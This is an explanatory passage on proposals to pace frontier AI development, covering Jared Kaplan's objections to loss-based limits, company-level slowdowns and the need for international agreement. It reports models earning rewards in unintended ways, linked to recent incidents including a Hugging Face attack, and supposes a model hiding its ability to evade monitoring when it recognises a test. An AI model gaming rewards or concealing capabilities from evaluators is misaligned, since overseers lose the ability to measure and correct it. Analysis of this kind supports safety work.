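Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these problems in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards, such as skill at solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

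Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat easily and at almost no cost by changing how they trained a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI had similarly traced much of the Hugging Face attack to models that earned rewards in unintended ways.

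These are strong objections to relying on loss alone, but not to having limits. Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly but are harder to make reliable. For example, a model that recognised a test of its ability to evade monitoring might hide that ability.

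#### Slowing down without an agreement

Companies have taken some steps alone. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. METR's measure of AI ability doubles about every 3.6 months, so 14 days is only about an eighth of that time. The wait could let staff catch an obvious fault, but probably not solve a hard alignment problem.

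A much longer delay would require rivals to join in, including some in other countries. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* points out that companies and governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary ones. In Lehane's *The AI policy window is open* (2026), the company also calls for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. An American law could settle who checks OpenAI and Anthropic and what happens if they break the rules, but a Chinese laboratory would be bound only if its government agreed to something similar.
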